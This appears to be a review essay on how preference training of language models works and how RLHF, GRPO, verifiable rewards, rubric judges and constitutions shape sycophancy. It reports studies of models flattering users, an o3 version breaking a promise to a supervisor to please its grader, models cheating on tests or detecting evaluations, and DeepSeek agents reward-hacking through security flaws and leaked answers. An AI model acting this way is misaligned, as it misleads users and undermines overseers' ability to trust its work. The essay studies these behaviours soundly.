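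All these tests count wrong answers, which captures only part of whether a model is good for users. Blank and colleagues cite studies that link sycophancy to dependence on the model, worse mental health and dangerous decisions. But *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that they do not evaluate how people perceive the answers. The rates above therefore don't show how often users would notice, mind or act on a sycophantic reply.

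### Raters, the Bradley–Terry fit or strong optimisation

RLHF could increase sycophancy because raters favour agreement, because the Bradley–Terry fit distorts their choices, or because strong optimisation magnifies a small flaw in the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the three together. For a prompt that states a false belief, let p be the share of the reference policy's answers that agree with it. At the RLHF optimum, that share changes by

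p · (1 − p) · ( average of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers − average of e^(r/β) over correcting answers ) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(r/β) over all answers. If the reference policy almost always corrects the user, p · (1 − p) is close to zero and training changes little.

When β is large, training changes the model only slightly, and whether it makes agreeing answers more or less common depends on whether they have a higher average reward than correcting answers. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, their average reward is higher exactly when the log-odds of people choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive on average.

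Using log-odds can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer 60% of the time over nine tenths of the corrections, but only 1% of the time over the clearest tenth. The agreeing answer wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so a small RLHF update makes agreement rarer. IPO averages win rates instead, so a similarly small IPO update would make agreement more common if answers were compared with those of the reference policy.

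Strong optimisation can reverse the outcome. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers correct the user and score 1. The other half agree with the user; nine tenths of these score 0, and the most charming tenth score 3. The agreeing answers average 0.3, and at β = 10 training lowers their share from 50% to 48%. Stronger optimisation, with a smaller β, raises their share to 52% at β = 1, 85% at β = 0.5 and almost 100% at β = 0.1, because the policy concentrates on the few answers with the highest scores.

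Shapira and colleagues also tested how public reward models score agreement with false suggestions. For each prompt containing a false suggestion, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from larger samples made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest.

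Sharma and colleagues found similar evidence when they tested the hardest misconceptions, picking the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. About 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic when they used Claude 2's reward model to pick, compared with about 25% when they used an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. Both methods chose from the same number of answers, so the difference came from the reward. These experiments suggest that the bias starts in the judgements and that optimisation increases it. They give little reason to blame the Bradley–Terry formula.

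Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts, because they may share any mistaken belief in the prompt. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from users rating answers to their own prompts, whereas InstructGPT's contractors mostly rated answers to other people's. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture.

### Whether another objective would help

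If the bias is in the comparisons, fitting them a different way should not remove it. Blank and colleagues tested this with the preference data for OLMo 3. In about half of the pairs, the "better" answer came from Qwen3-32B and the "worse" one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, with no rater involved. The larger model happens to give in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

| Preference training for OLMo 3 | Correct answers abandoned after an objection |
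|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| DPO on the full dataset | 32% |
| DPO on new answers from the two Qwen models | 35% |
| The same, with "better" and "worse" swapped | 0.6% |

Six other objectives used in place of DPO, including KTO and IPO, each made the model at least as sycophantic as DPO had. Training the model only to imitate the better answers increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Methods that contrast two answers teach the differences between the models that wrote them, and one of those differences was how sycophantic each model was.

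The data contained no obvious examples of sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples were conversations with more than one turn. Users corrected a fact in just 11 cases, and none of the replies was sycophantic. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples barely helped. Changing the source of the answers had a much larger effect. DPO on Tülu 3's original data slightly reduced sycophancy, but DPO more than doubled it when the two Qwen models wrote the answers to the same prompts.

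Shapira and colleagues suggest that replacing human raters with written rules or AI oversight could avoid the raters' biases, but the Qwen pairs passed on a bias even though no rater was involved.

Blank and colleagues did not test Nash learning, but its definition gives no reason to expect less sycophancy. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeable answer to the correct one, a Nash policy will also favour the agreeable answer. Training a separate policy for each group could increase sycophancy, since a group that shares a false belief may prefer answers that confirm it.

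A more direct remedy is to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

β · log( average of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers / average of e^(r/β) over correcting answers )

or zero if that is negative. In the example with the charming answers, a penalty of 0.86 at β = 0.5 returns the share of agreeing answers to 50%. This only restores the reference policy's level of sycophancy, which may already be high. It also requires a program that can recognise agreement, including agreement that is merely implied, and the policy may learn to exploit that program's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 study in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

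### Learning to please the grader

Even with an accurate reward, a model may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, instead of what users or developers want. Both tendencies produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards the right things. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart and applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

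The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents said that OpenAI's grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The difference between the two copies' code shows whose preference the model follows. They also ran the test with OpenAI's leadership in place of the users, and again with a fictional EU law.

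Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader, while their behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, adds a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but could finish its task only by using it.

| What the documents said | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
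|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task; OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty; OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the higher rate before it had seen the documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and in most tests the method correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please. They also applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. The cheating model's average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For o3, the increase over training was smaller on two of the four main coding tests, and the evidence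 there was mixed. The o3 versions tested had not gone through the safety training that OpenAI's released models receive.

These findings concern reinforcement learning in general. The graders in the documents were automated programs that score code, and the incentive to please a grader exists whether the reward comes from a Bradley–Terry model, a preference model or a set of software tests, so changing how RLHF models human preferences would not remove it. A model that pleases graders could also pass a sycophancy test by detecting that it was being tested, which limits how much developers can learn from pre-launch checks like the one OpenAI added in 2025.

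## What developers train with now

Developers have changed most parts of the InstructGPT pipeline since 2022, but not every change answers the critics. A developer can do any of the following:

- replace PPO with another optimiser and keep the reward model
- drop the separate reward model, as DPO does, and keep the Bradley–Terry formula
- take the reward from something other than people's comparisons, such as a program that checks answers
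- change the model of preference, so that it can represent cycles or lasting disagreement between people

Only developers who adopt a new model of preference fully accept the critique. Using a new source of reward avoids part of it, because when a program can check whether an answer is right, developers don't need a theory of how people choose. Most chatbot requests can't be checked this way, and for those developers still have to decide whose judgement counts and how to turn it into a reward.

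### Group relative policy optimisation

The most visible change is in the optimiser. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024 and used it in 2025 to train DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. GRPO works as follows:

1. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers.
2. A reward model, a program or a judge gives each answer a reward r.
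3. The algorithm standardises the rewards within the group, which gives each answer an advantage: A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. The policy trains on PPO's clipped objective with these advantages, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a maths problem and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four are right, each right answer gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

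GRPO replaces PPO's value network with the group average. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of a related training method, reports that this saves a lot of memory and computation. It also notes that GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage, so training penalizes a correct first step in a failed proof as much as the mistake that followed it.

### How GRPO combines preferences

GRPO accepts any numerical reward, as PPO does, so on its own it adds no new assumption about human preferences. But dividing by the standard deviation changes how the reward affects the policy. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where training ends up. They ignored the clipping and looked for policies that further training would leave unchanged.

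The RLHF optimum multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β). Statisticians call this logarithmic pooling, a weighted geometric average of two opinions, here those of the reference policy and the reward model. GRPO instead leads to

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / (1 − a(y)/β)

where a(y) is the average advantage that answer y receives in groups drawn from the trained policy. The different form comes partly from the standardised rewards and partly from the penalty. GRPO's penalty was meant to estimate the usual KL divergence, but Vojnovic and Yun show that its gradient matches that of the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

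One result is that GRPO can raise the probability of a rare answer much further than RLHF can. Suppose the reference policy gives the right answer once in a million attempts, right answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and β is 0.1. At the RLHF optimum, the policy is right about 2% of the time. With GRPO and groups of two, the formula gives 90%. In practice, the policy has to produce the right answer before it can learn from it, and at one in a million it may never do so.

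Standardising also discards the size of the reward gap. In a group of two answers, the better one gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whether their reward-model scores differ by 0.04 or 4 points. The table applies Vojnovic and Yun's formulas to two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, with β = 0.1.

| People who prefer A | RLHF gives A | GRPO on reward model scores | GRPO on one random person's choice |
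|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 95% | 55% |
| 60% | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 95% | 94% |

The levels are not strictly comparable between RLHF and GRPO because β weights a different penalty in each, so the useful comparison is down each column. With a fitted reward model, GRPO treats a 51% majority exactly like a 90% one. With very large groups, it gives A 99.8% of the time in all three rows.

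In the last column, the optimiser is the same but the reward comes from a different source. A randomly chosen person judges each pair of answers, and the winner gets the higher reward. The average advantage then depends on how often each answer wins. Vojnovic and Yun show that for groups of two, this part of the objective is the same as in Nash learning, apart from constants. GRPO can therefore work with a pairwise model of preference, but only if the developer supplies pairwise judgements instead of fixed scores.

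If developers subtract the group's average reward but do not divide by the standard deviation, the reward term is the same as in RLHF. DeepSeek's newest report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes centring the rewards within each group and does not mention rescaling them.

### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a more fundamental change by replacing the source of the reward. It uses tasks whose outcomes software can test, such as a sum with a known answer or a program with a set of tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this method keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model. The paper also attributes part of GRPO's success to the choice of tasks with verifiable rewards.

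The purest example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained from a base model with GRPO alone. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, quotes DeepSeek's reason for not using a learned reward model: such a model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training, meaning that the model being trained can score well by exploiting flaws in the reward. DeepSeek also tried scoring individual reasoning steps but gave up because steps were hard to define and hard to check, and a model that scored them would also be open to reward hacking.

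Such a reward uses no human comparisons, though people still choose the problems, write the tests and decide what counts as correct. Because the reward measures only what is tested, two correct solutions receive the same reward even if one is clear and the other unreadable. Their relative odds after training therefore depend on the reference policy and on chance.

By September 2026 DeepSeek had automated much of this work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* defines a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system, and describes training the model to build such tasks by rewarding it for making them difficult and correct. For programming, one agent picks a starting point in an existing project and writes the points to be tested. Another prepares the environment and removes traces of the solution. Several more attempt the task, and an inspector looks for errors and ways to cheat. Human opinion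 affects which tasks the model practises, but a test decides the reward. Employees and outside partners use the model in their own work and volunteer sessions and complaints, and DeepSeek turns the failures into new tasks.

Reward hacking still occurs when programs check a model's work. During this training, DeepSeek's agents exploited recently disclosed security flaws and obtained leaked answers from servers that distribute software packages. Like a labeller's judgement, a test can measure the wrong thing, but developers can inspect and fix the test.

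The same report shows a developer setting a trade-off by formula where earlier pipelines would have inferred it from labellers' choices. Longer reasoning tends to improve answers but costs time and money. Each answer's reward therefore loses

min( C, k(b) · reasoning length / reference length ), where k(b) = k₀ · exp( −(b − b_min) / τ )

Here b is an effort setting from 1 to 100, b_min is the lowest setting used in training, C caps the deduction, and k₀ and τ are constants. If τ were 25, raising the effort from 50 to 75 would cut the deduction per word to 37% of its previous level. Training compares answers only with others at the same setting. The same model can therefore give a quick reply to one user and a thorough reply to another, where a single reward would have led to one average length for both.

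### Rubrics and models that judge

Advice, explanations and creative writing can't be checked by running a test. For these, a growing number of developers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. A rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for warning about a dangerous interaction and 1 for clear writing. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to comparisons would instead weight the dose by how reliably labellers noticed whether it was correct.

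DeepSeek states the change most explicitly. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it says that conventional RLHF needs extensive human annotation to train a reward model that outputs a single number, and that it no longer uses such models. Instead, the policy itself acts as a "generative reward model", which is guided by rubrics and can reason before it scores an answer. DeepSeek trains the policy to judge and answer together. The company reports better performance with only a small set of human annotations, but its account of post-training includes no experiment that compares the generative reward model with the older kind.

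Having a model judge answers against a rubric removes the Bradley–Terry formula from the reward but keeps most of the other assumptions. The judge still gives each answer a score, and GRPO still maximises the average score. The rubric also has a single set of weights for its criteria. People who disagree about how blunt a doctor should be have no more influence on the reward than before, and possibly less, since whoever writes the rubric decides how blunt the answers should be. A judge that shares its parameters with the policy may also miss the same faults, so it could give high scores to answers that flatter the user.

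Experiments give limited support for rubrics as a training signal. In *CriPO* (2026), GRPO with rubric rewards raised the average benchmark scores of two small Qwen3 models by roughly four to five points. Training the same models to imitate answers written to fit the rubrics lowered their scores on most benchmarks. The paper's new method scored about one point higher than the best existing method. None of these tests measured whether people with different values preferred the results.

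Rubrics can have familiar flaws, such as rewarding verbosity. *AMARIS* (2026) presents a system that revises them during training. An AI analyst reads the policy's answers and looks for the flaw in the rubric that might have encouraged a bad habit. For a rubric that rewards verbosity, the analyst's instructions suggest a score of −1 for any answer that runs longer than three paragraphs when the user did not ask for that length. Some criteria stay fixed so that the revisions cannot replace the whole rubric. A rubric is easier to correct than a fitted reward model because someone can find the line responsible for a problem and change it.

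### Constitutions and specifications

A constitution or specification is more general and covers how a model should behave across all its work. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced training with a constitution in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Their model first answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a written principle, and revised them. The researchers trained it to imitate the revisions, then had it write pairs of answers, from which an AI judge chose the one that better fitted a principle. They trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness, and used it to train the model further with reinforcement learning.

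Constitutional AI changed the source of half the judgements from people to an AI but kept the same statistical method. The AI's choices trained the same kind of reward model as people's choices, so a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" still became a score, and the model still converted how often each answer was chosen into distances between scores.

OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on examples of reasoning that cite the relevant part of a safety specification. A judge with access to the specification then scores the model's answers during reinforcement learning. The safety training needs no human labels on answers, though other parts of the pipeline can still use comparisons.

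A written standard comes closer than a reward model to what Tan and colleagues want, but it still needs interpretation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) likens a model to a judge who must decide new cases from general rules and past decisions. When the rules don't settle a case, a human judge weighs the competing interests and gives reasons that later courts can follow or reject. In constitutional training, the AI grader makes the equivalent decision many thousands of times, and its scores directly train the policy. Two developers with the same constitution but different graders could train noticeably different models.

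### Merging specialists

DeepSeek's final stage has no reward at all. It trains separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, then trains one student to match them on answers that the student writes. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the loss for this "on-policy distillation" as

loss = sum over teachers i of w_i · KL( π ‖ π_i )

where w_i is the weight of teacher i. This stage replaced an earlier one of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers and V4.1-Flash more than 40.

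A distilled student inherits the model of preference used to train its teachers. If a teacher is the exact RLHF optimum for some reward, matching it is the same problem as maximising that reward with the KL penalty. If several teachers answer the same prompt, the loss is lowest at their weighted geometric average, which is logarithmic pooling again. Two equally weighted teachers that give an answer 90% and 50% of the time produce a student that gives it 75% of the time. DeepSeek aims for each prompt to draw on the relevant specialist, which should avoid most of this averaging. The method could in principle combine teachers trained on the preferences of different groups, but its averaging rule was not chosen for fairness.

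### Published recipes

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) shows how developers trained models before checkable rewards became common. In each of six rounds, annotators compared answers, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices. It used the reward model to select the best of several new answers for fine-tuning, then applied DPO. Meta had also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less compute and produced models that followed instructions better. Later that year, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published Tülu 3, which used DPO on pairs of answers judged mostly by GPT-4o, then PPO on checkable tasks.

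Unlike R1-Zero, the finished DeepSeek-R1 was trained with reward models for general requests, including one for helpfulness trained on another DeepSeek model's comparisons. DeepSeek added the reward models only near the end of training because longer use led to reward hacking. Alibaba also combined rules and an AI judge with a reward model trained on human preferences, according to its Qwen3 report (2025).

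Other 2025 reports describe judges that assess more than one answer at a time. Moonshot's Kimi K2 compares its own answers in pairs against rubrics and ranks them. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano uses a judge trained on human comparisons, which scores two answers at a time. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions verifiable rewards and generative judges but doesn't explain how Google combines them, and Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and training in character traits. These companies may train later models differently.

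| Model | Comparisons | Preference model | Optimiser | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Human rankings | Bradley–Terry | PPO | None |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Human | Bradley–Terry | Selection of best answers, then DPO | None; running code helped to filter examples |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Mostly by AI | Bradley–Terry, inside DPO | DPO, then PPO | Checkable tasks |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | By AI | Reward model for general requests | GRPO | Accuracy and format rules |
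| GPT-4o update (April 2025) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Reinforcement learning; algorithm undisclosed | Correctness, safety, users' thumbs |
| Qwen3 (2025) | Human | Reward model with a single score | GRPO for reasoning | Rules; AI judge with reference answers |
| Claude 4 (2025) | Human feedback; form undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Constitution; character training |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Undisclosed | Reward models; details undisclosed | Reinforcement learning; algorithm undisclosed | Checkable tasks; generative judges |
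| Kimi K2 (2025) | By the model, in pairs | Pairwise judge with rubrics | Policy gradient with a group average | Checkable tasks |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | Many pairs set by model size, with no rater | Bradley–Terry, inside DPO | DPO, then reinforcement learning | Checkable tasks |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | Human, used to train the judge | Pairwise generative judge | GRPO | Checkable tasks |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Few human annotations; form undisclosed | Generative judge with rubrics | GRPO, then distillation | Rules and tests |
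| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | Undisclosed; user feedback shapes tasks | No change from V4 announced | Group-based reinforcement learning, then distillation | Tests; length charge |

Most developers who disclose their optimiser now use DPO or methods that compare answers within a group, instead of PPO. The Bradley–Terry model has lasted longer than PPO, often as part of DPO. Nearly every training recipe disclosed since late 2024 includes tasks whose answers can be checked.

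### Nash learning and disagreement in production

None of the recipes in the table trains towards a Nash equilibrium or fits a reward model that retains information about annotators' disagreement. Companies that disclose little could be using such methods privately, but the more open developers, who explain their other choices at length, don't mention them.

Of the methods developers use now, pairwise judges come closest to the proposed alternatives. A judge that reads two answers together can produce a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. By using such judges, Moonshot and Nvidia have dropped the requirement that each answer have its own score when it is judged. They then turn the results into a ranking or an average for each answer and train the policy to maximise it. If the reward were the share of comparisons an answer wins against the policy's other answers, it would be the same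 reward that Swamy and colleagues use to approach the Nash equilibrium. Neither company presents its method that way or reports looking for cycles.

According to its 2025 report, Cohere trained Command A partly with self-improving robust preference optimisation, which teaches a model both to write answers that are hard to improve on and to improve on a given answer. The objective is close to the Stackelberg game between a leader and a follower, and it doesn't assume Bradley–Terry. Cohere recommends the method for its robustness, not as a way to handle cyclic preferences, and uses an ordinary reward model at other stages.

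Disagreement among raters has had even less attention, although it is the better-supported half of the critique. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a research experiment that builds five versions of a dataset from the same human ratings and trains a model on each with DPO. One version keeps every rater's response, while others combine the responses first, and each reflects a different view of what disagreement means. The DPO loss is the same every time, so disagreement affects which pairs the model sees, but the model still learns one set of scores that doesn't represent it. Developers do give users control through settings such as DeepSeek's effort dial, which helps with differences people know about and can name, such as how long they are willing to wait.

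### Why developers changed

Developers give mostly practical reasons for their choices. DeepSeek complains about how much annotation reward models need, and Meta chose DPO partly because it used less computing. Saving computing is a good explanation for dropping the value network but a weaker one for the move to generative judges. A judge that reasons before scoring saves people's time, but it uses far more computing per answer than a reward model that outputs one number.

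The other recurring reason is stability. DeepSeek avoided learned rewards in R1-Zero, limited them in R1 and replaced them in V4, and in the first two cases it named reward hacking as the problem. DeepSeek thus accepts one part of the critique, that a score fitted to judgements is not safe to maximise without limit. That concern would apply even if the Bradley–Terry model described people perfectly, because a reward model trained on limited data would still have errors to exploit.

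The rise of checkable tasks probably matters most. Companies now compete on programming, mathematics and long tasks that use tools, where a test gives a better training signal than an opinion. The evaluation of V4.1-Flash concentrates on reasoning and agentic tasks. AMAImedia's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a copy of DeepSeek's model card, describes the post-training as a standard recipe "without algorithmic modifications", with all the substantive changes in the data. A company that gains this much from better tasks has little reason to work on a better theory of preference. Checkable tasks can't explain everything, because Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 kept reward models for general requests, and DeepSeek later replaced its reward models for those requests too.

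There is little sign that the theoretical critique itself drove these decisions. Developers persuaded by the arguments about cycles or distortion would probably have kept people's comparisons and fitted them differently. Most instead kept a single score and looked for a better source for it. The training experiments gave them some grounds for this, since replacing the Bradley–Terry model did not reliably produce better policies. But the benchmarks in developers' reports, like most of those experiments, don't measure how well a policy serves people who disagree, so a recipe could keep improving on them and still leave out the same minority.
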